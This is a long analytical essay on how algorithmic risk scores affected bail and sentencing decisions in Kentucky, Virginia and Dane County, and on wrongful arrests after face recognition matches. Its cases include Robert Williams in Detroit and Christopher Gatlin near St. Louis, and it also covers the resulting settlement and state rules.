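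In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants rated low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and judges could override a recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk." Albright studied about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013. About 90% of defendants were rated low or moderate risk, but before the law judges had granted bail without money in only 32% of cases, so the legislature was in effect asking them to be much more lenient.

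She first compared the change in lenient bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants. Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

For her second method, Albright compared only defendants near the cutoff. A person with 13 points was "moderate" and got the lenient recommendation, while a person with 14 was "high" and did not, although their records were likely to be similar. After the law took effect, the rate of lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points higher just below the cutoff than just above it. The recommendation could not explain all of that gap, because a gap of 6.5 percentage points had existed before the law. "High" sounds worse than "moderate," and people just above the cutoff were more likely to have an earlier felony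 conviction. Albright subtracted the earlier gap, which left 6.2 percentage points.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, so some of the effect might have come from judges hearing the level for the first time. To estimate how often they had already used it, she looked at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which implies that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After correcting for the other 20%, she estimated the effect of the recommendation alone at 4.6 to 6.2 points.

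About five or six more of every hundred defendants near the cutoff avoided money bail because the law attached a recommendation to a risk level that judges usually already knew. Only 16% of defendants near the cutoff had been getting lenient bail, so this is a relative increase of 30 to 40%, which gives a very different impression of the same result.

A further check makes it harder to argue that judges were simply learning something new. Albright looked at people who faced only misdemeanor charges and had none of the checklist's risk factors. Judges need little help from software to see that such people are low risk, yet lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66%.

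### Who takes the blame for a mistake

Albright argues that a recommendation makes some mistakes less damaging for the judge. People can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when she detains someone who would have stayed out of trouble. A judge who worries about her reputation therefore has a reason to be harsh. A recommendation to release lets her say that she followed a policy the legislature had set, which shifts some of the blame to whoever designed it.

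In her model, the judge weighs the risk and consequences of a visible mistake after release against those of detaining someone. If a recommendation only conveyed information about risk, it should have had no effect in Kentucky, where judges already had the risk levels. If it made a bad release less damaging to the judge, lenient decisions should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk ones. The second prediction fits the data much better.

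This is good evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges, but it does not prove that they wanted protection from blame. The recommendation came from a statute, and some judges may have followed it because they felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes, others because agreeing was easier than giving a reason for refusing. Either motive would produce the same pattern. Albright claims only that her results are consistent with lower liability. She supports that reading with anecdotes, including a report that New York judges said in court they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

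By the same logic, a harsh recommendation should make leniency riskier for the official. Albright cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Critics said, among other things, that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. The evidence for this effect is only anecdotal, because Kentucky's law contained no harsh recommendations.

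Judges can therefore blame the tool, while the people who built or bought it can say the judge was responsible. Albright gives a health care example of a developer making this kind of defense. After researchers found racial bias in an algorithm that helped select patients for extra care, its developer answered that the recommendation was "just one of many data elements" used. Her Kentucky findings are evidence against this kind of argument, because the judges there also had many other facts and the recommendation still changed their decisions.

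The two excuses conflict if both are claims about what caused the decision. A judge who says she released a man because of the recommendation is admitting she relied on it, which a vendor denies by saying the judge decided independently. They can't both be right about the same decision, although each may sound convincing on its own.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Bail decisions are quick and concern a short list of risks. Sentencing also involves punishment and culpability, so a judge has more reasons to depart from a risk score. Virginia began using risk scores for nonviolent felony and sex offenders in the early 2000s. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies the results.

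For nonviolent offenders, a score below a cutoff produced a recommendation to divert the person from jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges still used their discretion heavily, diverting fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

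To find out whether the scores had changed the overall level of punishment, they then compared offenders who were eligible for risk assessment with those who were not, before and after Virginia introduced it. For nonviolent offenders, they call the net effect on both the chance of incarceration and the length of sentences "a precisely estimated null." Longer sentences for people with high scores balanced out shorter ones for people with low scores, so someone who looked only at Virginia's totals could have concluded that the scores had no effect.

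Judges departed from the scores in consistent ways. The tool gave young people high scores because youth predicts reoffending, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 points relative to older defendants. It actually rose by 4 points. The judges' independent judgment protected many young people from the tool, but not all of them, since adopting the scores still caused the 4-point rise.

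Discretion also had drawbacks. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores widened racial disparities, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for black defendants. But disparities did grow in the courts where the scores seemed to influence judges most, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward black defendants with the same scores. It would therefore be wrong to blame only the scores or only the judges for the disparity in those courts.

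Average sentences for sex offenders fell after Virginia introduced that tool, even though the state used it only to authorize longer sentences for people with high scores. People just above the relevant cutoff did receive sentences 34% longer than people just below it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores protected judges politically, which is close to Albright's explanation. Many judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac did not test their explanation directly.

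The scores' influence on nonviolent sentencing in Virginia also seemed to fade over time, perhaps because judges did not find them useful. Familiarity seems to have made these judges less reliant on the scores, whereas people who fear automation bias usually expect officials to check software less as they get used to it.

### What overrides reveal

Frequent overrides suggest that judges don't simply approve whatever the software recommends, but they don't show that the judges' own decisions are better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. They found that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the rest did better.

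According to a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*, the better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult, facts that the researchers had to collect from case reports. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does not predict misconduct especially well. The sample had 62 judges, so these patterns are only suggestive.

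Albright reports that Angelova and colleagues also found judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. The arrest did not change the risk posed by new defendants, but it may have made judges worry more about how a bad release would look. This fits the idea that fear of blame affects bail decisions, though the arrest may instead have made judges see other defendants as more dangerous.

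Whether an override improves a decision depends on the tool and the judge. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA automatically would have been less accurate than leaving decisions to the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail from too many people who posed no problem.

When asking whether a risk score caused a decision, it matters less whether a judge's overrides are good than whether she is willing to make them. If she often rejects the tool's advice, her agreement in a particular case is better evidence of her own opinion than the agreement of a judge who never rejects it. That evidence is still incomplete, because she may reject the advice in easy cases and follow it in close ones.

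### How modest are the effects?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They point to the null result in Dane County, the frequency of overrides and the declining use of scores in Virginia. The laboratory studies they review also found modest effects. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) found that participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Green and Chen (2019) found that advice made people's predictions more accurate, but that people still did considerably worse than the algorithm.

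However, laboratory participants don't risk their reputations if a released defendant commits another crime. If recommendations influence judges partly by giving them political cover, laboratory experiments will miss that part of the effect.

The review's conclusion about the size of the effects is reasonable, but some of its support is weaker than it looks. The null result in Dane County was about errors, but the judge's decisions did move toward the recommendations. The review also reports that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts show that rate for judges who had not seen it. The review does not list Albright's study in its references, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that their search may have missed relevant work.

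They also describe a pooled result from 22 earlier studies as small. In that result, the use of risk tools was associated with an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. If half of all defendants would otherwise have gone to jail, that ratio would lower the share to about 39%, which most people would not call small. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the better-designed studies deserve more weight.

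Those studies' results are more similar than their headlines suggest. In Dane County, seeing the PSA raised judges' agreement with its recommendations by 5.6 percentage points. In Kentucky, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail at the margin by 4.6 to 6.2 points. In Virginia, barely qualifying for diversion lowered the chance of incarceration by 6 points. These numbers measure different things, and their closeness is partly a coincidence, but in each case roughly one decision in twenty changed. The change was larger for some groups, such as people in Dane County with a score of 5.

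An effect of that size is modest for a policy, though large for the people affected. Most decisions would have been the same without the software, which supports the sign-off defense. A county that said its software made no difference would have been right in the great majority of these cases, but it would also have said so in the cases where the software did change the decision.

The absence of over-reliance does not help the county much either, since even reasonable reliance on a score can change a decision.

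### From an average to one defendant

Suppose a court hears 1,000 bail cases a year and, without risk scores, its judges would detain 300 people. The county then introduces a risk-scoring tool, and the scores lead the judges to detain 50 people they would have released and release 50 they would have detained. They still detain 300 people, so a study that compares the totals finds an average effect of zero.

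Yet the scores changed 100 decisions, and in 50 of them the defendant was jailed instead of released. Those 50 people are one in six of the 300 in jail. Judges in another county might also detain 300 people without reading any of the scores, and there the sign-off defense would be true for every defendant.

Researchers can often tell these two counties apart by looking at high and low scores separately, as they did in Dane County and Virginia. This works only when the direction of the change in judges' decisions depends on the score. If a high score makes some judges harsher and others suspicious of the tool, the changes can cancel out even among people with the same score.

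A good trial can establish the minimum number of decisions a risk score changed, but not the exact number. In the Dane County trial, of every 100 people with a new-crime score of 5 whose judge had the PSA, 55 had to post cash bail. The other half of the trial, in which judges did not have the PSA, suggests that 42 would have had to do so anyway. The PSA must therefore account for at least 13 of the 55, or about 24%. If it also moved some people from cash bail to a signature bond, it must have moved more than 13 the other way. Without further assumptions, the averages are even compatible with the PSA having changed all 55 decisions, although that is implausible.

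A man in this group who had to post cash bail can say there was at least a 24% chance that the PSA made the difference, subject to sampling error, but this falls far short of showing that it probably did. The county can't use the trial to show that it didn't, because 24% is a minimum. The trial also can't identify which of the 55 people the PSA affected. One man may have missed court so often that any judge would have demanded cash, while for another the score may have settled a close decision, and the percentages would be the same if their situations were reversed.

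Details of a hearing can considerably shift the odds that a risk score changed the decision. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing in Dane County for a man with three pending misdemeanor cases, one involving a violent fight with his fiancée. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the defense asked for a signature bond. Asmus, the official deciding bail, called it "a close call," ordered a signature bond and said that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment." He might have chosen the signature bond anyway, but his description of the case makes it much more likely than the average suggests that the assessment changed his decision.

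A defendant like Loomis has less relevant evidence to draw on. The Dane County and Kentucky studies concern bail, and Virginia's scores came with recommendations built into its sentencing guidelines, whereas Loomis's judge had a COMPAS bar chart and a warning not to use it to set the sentence. The Virginia results make it plausible that a high score can lengthen a sentence even when the judge has plenty of other information, but also that a judge would look at the score and give the sentence he already intended. An average effect cannot rule out either possibility in a particular case.

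## What does an "investigative lead only" policy require?

The bail and sentencing studies concern people who were already in court when a judge saw their scores. In a face search, police start with a picture of a stranger and the software returns similar faces, often making a suspect of someone officers had no other reason to investigate. It is therefore usually easier to tell what the software contributed to one arrest than what a risk score contributed to one sentence.

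Many police departments have a rule that a candidate match, a face that face recognition software returns as similar to the searched image, is an investigative lead only. It may direct an inquiry but does not by itself justify an arrest. Departments cite the rule after mistaken arrests. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan filed a complaint in 2020 over the arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit police responded that face recognition is "used to generate leads only," according to WGCU News (2020).

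An "investigative lead only" policy is the sign-off defense written as a rule. If a match can only start an investigation, the grounds for an arrest must come from what officers find afterwards. But the defense depends on whether officers actually followed the policy. It also depends on what the department accepts as further investigation, which early policies left almost entirely to the detective.

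### What the rule forbids and what it leaves open

The Detroit Police Department's directive *Facial Recognition*, which took effect on September 19, 2019, allows face searches only in investigations of violent crimes and the most serious home invasions. Every report of a match must include a notice that the result "IS NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION OF ANY SUBJECT" and that further investigation must establish any connection to the crime. Violations count as major misconduct, and the penalty is dismissal.

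The International Association of Chiefs of Police similarly advises that a match is "a strong clue, and nothing more," which officers must corroborate with other facts (quoted in Wessler, 2024, *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*). Wessler, an ACLU lawyer who represented Williams, thinks such warnings don't work, but he reports that they are standard practice among police departments and the companies that sell the software.

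The idea behind the rule is sensible, because a face match can work like an anonymous tip. Police often act on tips that could never justify an arrest. If a tip gives a detective a man's name, and she then finds the stolen goods in his garage, the goods justify the arrest and it hardly matters how unreliable the tip was.

However, the Detroit directive does not define "further investigation." A detective could spend a week on phone records or ten minutes on a photo lineup and claim to have done it. The directive contains no rules about lineups, no list of acceptable evidence, and no requirement to tell a magistrate how the search went. It also has no instructions for a detective who looks for other evidence and finds none.

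Detroit's policy is much more specific about checking the match than about the evidence of guilt, which it leaves undefined. An examiner who finds a lead must "corroborate" it with at least one other examiner and a supervisor, and all of them must sign. They are judging whether two photographs look alike, so their agreement may make the match more reliable, but it isn't evidence that the person in the database was at the scene.

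### From a video still to a name

The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes Williams's case as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false face match. The case is also unusually well documented. Jennifer Coulson, the Michigan State Police examiner who ran the search, described it under oath in *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2023). Williams's lawyers set out the rest in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023). Detroit settled without admitting liability, so claims that appear only in the complaint are allegations.

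On October 2, 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. He was inside for two minutes, wearing a baseball cap and often looking down, and the cameras filmed him from above. According to the complaint, Detroit police took their first investigative step five months later, in March 2019, when they requested a face search.

A person can first stop an error when choosing the probe image, which is the image to be searched. Software compares the details of a face with those in stored photographs, so shadows, blur, a turned head or a hat brim leave it less to compare. Coulson chose one of the three stills she received, cropped out the other people and made no other changes. She considered the image suitable, although Detroit's then police chief, James Craig, later conceded that it was blurry. Either she or the Detroit officers who sent it could have rejected it, but Detroit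 had no policy on image quality at the time.

The database matters as much as the image. Michigan's database contains mugshots and driver's license photos, including those from expired licenses. If the thief has no photograph there, every candidate is wrong, but the software can still return a full list of people who look somewhat like him.

Coulson's search used two algorithms on the state database. Each returns either 243 candidates ranked by similarity or none, so the length of the list does not reflect how many people closely resemble the thief. Both returned full lists, while a search of an FBI database returned nothing. An expired license photo of Williams was ninth on one list, and he did not appear on the other.

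An examiner then compares the probe image with the candidates, feature by feature. Coulson testified that she looks at the eyes, nose, mouth, ears, facial hair and proportions of the face. She usually checks about the first 25 candidates when the image is clear, and up to 150 when it is poor. She could see the ranking and the similarity scores, but said she does not look at the scores. She chose Williams because she found many similarities, including the shape of his nose and the growth of his facial hair. She could not remember how many other candidates she had compared, or whether she had continued after reaching him.

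This was the best opportunity to catch the mistake, because Coulson had the most information. She knew that the second algorithm had not returned Williams. When asked what she did with that fact, she answered, "Nothing," and no protocol required her to do anything. She also had not checked whether his license photo was current. According to the complaint, the state had a newer one that did not come up as a likely match. Both results were reasons to doubt the match, though neither proved him innocent, since software can miss the right person when the image is poor.

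A senior manager then reviewed Coulson's choice. She received only the lead report, without the candidate lists or Coulson's notes on the comparison. She agreed with the report, but she could not have known that Williams was ninth on one list and missing from the other.

Coulson objected when a lawyer said that the search had "identified" Williams, and explained that it was meant to find "a viable candidate" whom the police should investigate further. The report that the state police sent to Detroit on March 11, 2019, had a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification, was an investigative lead only and was not probable cause, the level of evidence that police need for an arrest. The warning was more explicit than Detroit's own policy six months later, which did not mention probable cause.

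### From a name to a warrant

Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May 2019. According to the ACLU's complaint, Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, and Bussa never checked where he had been. The complaint also describes thefts from other stores that Bussa thought the same man had probably committed. Police had a license plate from those cases, and it had no connection to Williams.

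Bussa tried to find an eyewitness. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds in a well-lit part of the store. But Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court, and when Bussa tried to arrange a lineup with an employee, the employee never took part. Bussa then turned to a loss-prevention consultant who had not been in the store that day and had only watched the security video.

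On July 30, 2019, the consultant viewed six photographs, compared them with a still from the video that she had brought, and picked the one of Williams. According to the complaint, another detective had already told her about the face recognition match, and he and Bussa stood close by as she chose.

A lineup is supposed to test a witness's memory of a person, but this consultant had no memory of the thief. She was repeating Coulson's task of comparing a poor image with license photos, but with no evident training and knowing that software had already found someone.

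Bussa wrote his request for an arrest warrant the same day. He reported that face recognition "came back with a hit" for Williams and that the consultant had picked him from a lineup. According to the complaint, he did not disclose that the consultant was not an eyewitness, that the probe image was poor or that the matching photo had expired. Because nobody from his chain of command was in the office, a timekeeping sergeant with no investigative experience approved the request. A prosecutor authorized it on August 24, and a magistrate received it the next day and then issued the warrant, both without having the video.

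By then at least six people had approved some part of the process after the software returned Williams's photo: Coulson, her reviewer, Bussa, the sergeant, the prosecutor and the magistrate. These approvals were a weaker check than their number suggests, because the later approvers knew less about the search. Coulson had two lists with hundreds of candidates, her reviewer had one pair of photographs, and the magistrate had the word "hit." Each new approval made the case look stronger, but only people earlier in the process had the information that gave reason to doubt it.

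Officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his family on January 9, 2020, and held him for about 30 hours. The county prosecutor later apologized. PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* quotes her as saying the case "should not have been issued based on the DPD investigation." Her criticism of the police work was justified. But if the complaint is right, police had no suspect before the search and nothing else ever led them to Williams, so they would not have arrested him without the match.

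Detroit's mayor, police chief and county prosecutor defended the September 2019 policy by claiming it would have prevented the arrests of Williams and another man, Michael Oliver, according to BridgeDetroit's *10 things Detroiters should know about DPD's facial recognition policy*. They have a point about Williams, because the policy limits searches to certain crimes and shoplifting isn't one of them. The lead-only wording would have added little, since the report in Bussa's file already had a similar warning. The policy had also been in force for almost four months when officers arrested Williams on the earlier warrant.

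The 2023 arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, tested the wording itself. Police were investigating an armed robbery and carjacking, for which the policy allowed a search. According to a letter from the ACLU of Maryland to the Maryland State Police, the only further step police took was a photo lineup. The witness picked Woodruff, and a prosecutor dropped the case a month after her arrest.

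### A second look at the same resemblance

A witness who picks the matched man from a lineup does not independently confirm the match. The software looks for people who resemble the culprit, so when it makes a mistake, it often finds an innocent person with a similar face. That resemblance can then mislead the witness. The software and the witness are therefore more likely to be wrong about the same man than if their choices were independent.

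Suppose software compares a probe image with photographs of 10 million different people and wrongly accepts one innocent person in a million. Each search then produces about ten false candidates. If the culprit is in the database and the software finds him, he is one of about eleven candidates. If he is not in the database, all of the roughly ten candidates are innocent. The chance that police have the wrong man is therefore far higher than the one-in-a-million error rate, which applies to each comparison.

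Suppose next that examiners narrow each list to a single lead, and that in 1,000 cases, 500 leads are the culprit and 500 are innocent lookalikes. If witnesses pick the culprit out of a lineup 80% of the time, they make 400 correct identifications. The innocent suspects are the closest lookalikes among 10 million people, so witnesses might pick them as often as 40% of the time. They would then make 200 false identifications, and a third of the people they identified would be innocent. If they picked innocent suspects only 5% of the time, as they might with ordinary ones, they would make 25 false identifications, and about 6% of the people they identified would be innocent.

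A magistrate could not tell from the paperwork which of these situations had occurred, because in both the detective would report a match and a witness who picked the same person.

Assuming that half the leads are right could be generous. According to the ACLU's complaint, Craig, the former police chief, estimated that face recognition used by itself would misidentify people 96% of the time. This was a rough guess that didn't account for human examiners, but it gives little support for calling a match "a strong clue."

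Evidence that does not depend on a suspect's appearance avoids this problem. Resembling a thief does not make it more likely that a man's phone was near the store. If 1% of innocent suspects' phones happened to be there, phone records would wrongly support only 5 of the 500 false leads. Fingerprints, DNA or a stolen watch would also be independent of appearance, even if police looked for them only because of the match.

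An eyewitness can partially check a facial recognition match. The Shinola salesperson had seen the thief up close and heard him speak, so she might have noticed a difference that the camera missed. Her answer would have been some evidence, especially if she had rejected Williams, but she could still have mistaken a close lookalike for the thief. The consultant had seen only the video, so her choice added almost nothing.

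The way police choose fillers, the other people in a lineup, makes the problem worse. Fillers normally fit a general description, such as age, sex, race and build, but the software chose the suspect because his face resembled the culprit's. His photograph is therefore likely to look the most like the person the witness remembers out of the six, even if he is innocent. Wessler reports that after Woodruff's arrest became public, Detroit's police chief acknowledged that officers could taint a lineup by presenting "a person who looks most like the suspect."

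### How well people check candidate matches

The same concern applies to examiners, who also look at faces that the software selected for their similarity. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) measured how well people judge such faces, using a system that screened passport applications for fraud. Participants saw a photograph with a list of candidates from the passport database and had to decide whether the person in the photograph was on the list.

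Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces and more than 60% of the children's. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better, but specially trained and experienced facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than either group. This suggests that practice alone does not make people good at the task, but that training, selection or both can help considerably. Even good examiners seem to make many mistakes, and passport photos are usually much clearer than stills from a store's security camera.

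Coulson had taken two outside courses in comparing faces, one from the FBI, and had some in-house training. That is more training than most detectives have, but the experiment cannot show whether she would have performed like the examiners or the passport officers it tested.

Knowing the first person's answer can also influence a reviewer. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. Some saw a label saying that a computer or a human had already judged the pair to be the same person or different people. The labels shifted the volunteers' ratings by about one step on the scale, regardless of whether the earlier judgment supposedly came from a computer or a human.

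The volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones just as well as before, but they changed how much similarity they required before calling a pair a match. If professional reviewers react the same way, a "match" label makes them more likely to approve both correct and false matches. The volunteers were not police examiners, so the size of the effect could differ in practice.

Coulson's reviewer was in a similar position because she received one pair of photographs in a report that already presented Williams as a lead. The reviewer's check would have been more independent if she had received the full candidate lists without knowing whom Coulson had chosen. Detroit's 2019 requirement of a second examiner and a supervisor did not include this precaution.

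### What the June 2024 settlement changed

Detroit began tightening its rules before it settled with Williams. In August 2023, days after The New York Times reported Woodruff's arrest, the Detroit Police Department revised *Facial Recognition* (2023) to require written approval from two commanders before any arrest or warrant request that followed a match. By March 2024 the department was also using double-blind sequential lineups, according to *Facial Recognition* (2024), its presentation to its civilian oversight board. In such a lineup, the officer running it does not know which person is the suspect, and the witness sees one photograph at a time.

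The *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) lets the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan enforce these and other protections for four years, during which the department may not weaken them. The table compares the Williams investigation, as his complaint describes it, with the rules that the ACLU of Maryland attached to its letter.

| Williams investigation | Rules under the settlement |
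|---|---|
| A match and a lineup choice supported the warrant request | Officers need additional independent, reliable evidence |
| The match was the only reason to put Williams in a lineup | A supervisor must first confirm an independent basis for suspecting the person |
| A consultant who had only seen the video made the choice | Only someone who saw the suspect in person may take part |
| The lead detective stood nearby | Nobody who knows which photograph shows the suspect may be present for a photo lineup |
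| A detective told the consultant about the match | Officers may not tell a witness about the match |
| The warrant request left out the weaknesses of the search | The lead report must accompany the warrant request |

Most of these rules make a lineup fairer but not independent of the match. A witness may still pick a close lookalike of the culprit, even if the officer showing the lineup knows nothing about the case and doesn't mention software.

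The settlement also bans lineup photographs that come from a face search. This rule would not have protected Williams, because Bussa had already replaced the expired license photo with a current one. A different photograph does not help if it still shows the lookalike. The independent-basis requirement protects people much more, because police must find another reason to suspect someone before showing his face to a witness.

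The new lead report would also have given the magistrate better information. The report must describe any weaknesses in the probe image and list how many photographs of the candidate are in the database and when they were taken, so the expired license and the newer photo would both have been on record. But it has no space for the candidate's rank, so a magistrate might still not learn that the candidate was ninth on one list and absent from another.

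The rules still leave some room for judgment. The directive lists eyewitness testimony as a possible source of probable cause, although a match and a lineup identification together are not enough. A witness's statement that Williams's car was outside the store would clearly add something, but a description of the thief as a large man in a cap would add very little, because it fits so many people. The two commanders have to decide whether such evidence is sufficient.

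Detroit also agreed to train its detectives and to audit arrests and warrants from February 2017 to August 2023 that followed a face recognition lead. If auditors find an arrest or warrant that rested only on a match, or on a match and a lineup, the department must notify the prosecutor.

Detroit police now use face recognition far less. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* gives 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. The settlement probably contributed to this decline, but the earlier rule changes, the lawsuits and the bad publicity may have contributed too. The figures don't show whether the remaining searches are more reliable, or how many crimes went unsolved because police did not search.

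Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. In the other eight, the detective received no name. Examiners may have rejected the candidates, which would mean human review was working as intended, or the software may have returned none.

### Independent evidence in Maryland and New Jersey

Maryland made its version of the rule law in 2024. Under the statute, a face recognition result may not be the sole basis for probable cause or a positive identification. Police must support the result with "additional, independently obtained evidence" that establishes probable cause or a positive identification, according to the ACLU of Maryland's quotation of the law.

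This is stricter than a warning on a lead report, but "independently obtained" could mean more than one thing. On a loose reading, a lineup qualifies because it is a separate procedure from the search. A witness who picks someone has also made a positive identification, which appears to be what the statute requires. On a very strict reading, police could not use anything they looked for because of the match. This would exclude phone records and even stolen goods, making a lead useless.

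A better test is whether the suspect's resemblance to the culprit could explain the evidence by itself. It could explain why a witness picked the suspect from a lineup, but not what phone records show. This test fits the purpose of independent corroboration, which is to link a person to an event through evidence that the algorithm's output neither produced nor shaped.

The ACLU of Maryland asked the state police to say, in the model policy that the statute requires them to write, that a lineup after a face search does not count as independent evidence. It suggested using Detroit's wording. The organization campaigns against police use of face recognition, but a department that wants to keep using face searches has the same reason to adopt this rule, because treating the lineup as independent evidence counts the same resemblance twice.

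A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). A rule at the warrant stage could help in cases like Williams's, where the magistrate was the last person able to stop the arrest. But if the rule only requires some evidence besides the match, a detective could still satisfy it with a lineup built around the same face.

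## What did police do after the software returned a match?

Robert Williams's lawsuit documented almost every step between a video still and his arrest. Most arrests after a face search leave no such record, so reporters and researchers have had to piece together from police files how officers treat a match.

### Records from 23 police departments

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) is the widest search of this kind. Its reporters used government contracts, press reports and public records requests to identify 75 departments that use face recognition. Forty of them shared records of cases in which face recognition had led to arrests, but 17 of those departments gave too little detail to tell whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the other 23 had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these arrests broke the department's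 own rules.

Some officers wrote about a match as if it proved the suspect's identity. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match," and another said that police had used the software to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief.

The figure of 15 in 23, or nearly two-thirds, is a share of departments, not arrests. A department is included whether it made one uncorroborated arrest or fifty. If only one in every 100 arrests after a match lacked independent evidence, a department that had made 100 arrests after a match would still have about a 63% chance of having made at least one without such evidence. The finding is therefore consistent with occasional lapses as well as routine ones.

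The 23 departments were also not a random sample. The share of all 75 departments that had made an uncorroborated arrest could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the other 52 had, to 89%, if all of them had. Departments that keep detailed records may be more careful than the rest, in which case the true share is probably higher than among the 23. The 75 are a small part of the total, since Clearview AI, a leading vendor, has told potential investors that 3,100 departments use its tools.

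Another difficulty is what counts as independent evidence. According to *Arrested by AI*, the project's Online News Association award entry, police often "confirmed" a match with a photo lineup or by comparing the faces themselves. The reporters were right not to accept either as independent, because both can repeat the software's mistake. But a detective who considered a lineup corroboration may have believed she was following department policy.

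In Florence, Kentucky, police made four arrests without independent corroboration. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still pending when the Post published its investigation. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, told the Post that he trusts officers to identify suspects, including those found with AI, and that "we have to allow officers to use common sense." A Florence detective has since been sued for wrongful arrest, and ID Tech reports that a federal judge allowed the suit to proceed in November 2026.

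The guilty plea suggests that at least one of the four matches was correct. But the officers still relied on the match alone, because they had no other evidence when they made the arrest. Police can rely on software just as heavily when they arrest a thief as when they arrest an innocent person, though only the wrongful arrest is likely to make the news.

Clare Garvie had found the same practice in a 2022 report for a privacy research center at Georgetown University. She told Grid in *Can police use facial recognition as probable cause?* (2022) that most if not all of the policies she had read called a match an investigative lead only. Yet she knew of half a dozen cases in which a face search was the only thing linking the arrested person to the crime. Her count doesn't show how common such arrests are, but it means police were making them well before the Post's investigation.

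### Christopher Gatlin and the photo lineup

Records from individual cases give a better idea of what officers did with a match. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis. According to The Washington Post, Detective Matthew Shute began by studying the video, asking around at homeless shelters and repeatedly calling Feldman, who had a brain injury from the beating and remembered almost nothing.

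Months later, Shute uploaded a still of one attacker, whose face was partly hidden by a hood and a surgical mask. The program searched a database of more than 250,000 mug shots and returned several people, including Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four. The program's manual called for a high-quality image, and the city's policy warned officers not to use a result as the sole basis for any decision.

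In August 2021 officers showed Feldman six photographs. He told them again that he remembered very little. He narrowed the six to two, then put Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile and said of the other man, "I want to say it's him." The officers did not immediately accept his choice. Feldman then brought Gatlin's photograph back, unsure which man it was, and a second detective, Matthew Welle, encouraged him to picture both men in a stocking cap. When Feldman picked Gatlin, Welle said "Okay!" and had him sign the photograph.

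That choice was the only evidence police had when they filed their complaint. If the lineup was meant to test the software's match to Gatlin, Feldman's first answer counted against it. The officers kept going until they got an answer that agreed with the software's result.

Gatlin would almost certainly not have become a suspect without the search. Months of investigation had not turned up his name, and Shute later acknowledged that Gatlin had no apparent ties to the scene. Gatlin owned a truck and rarely took the train. He thinks he was at home with his family that morning, but police first approached him eight months after the attack, when he had no way to prove it.

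He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release and had to go back. The match was still a but-for cause of the whole detention, since without the arrest he would not have been wearing a monitor. A judge watched the lineup video in February 2024 and immediately ruled that the identification could not be used in court. When Shute was asked at that hearing if he considered this a reliable way to identify a suspect, he answered, "I do not." Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

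Someone who already knows the suspect should be better than a stranger at rejecting a lookalike, but that is of little use if they don't feel free to say no. In 2022, Maryland transit police asked Alonzo Sawyer's probation officer to confirm a match. According to the Post, they pressured the probation officer into a false confirmation, which he retracted only after Sawyer's wife drove 90 miles to confront him.

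### Kimberlee Williams and the bank investigator

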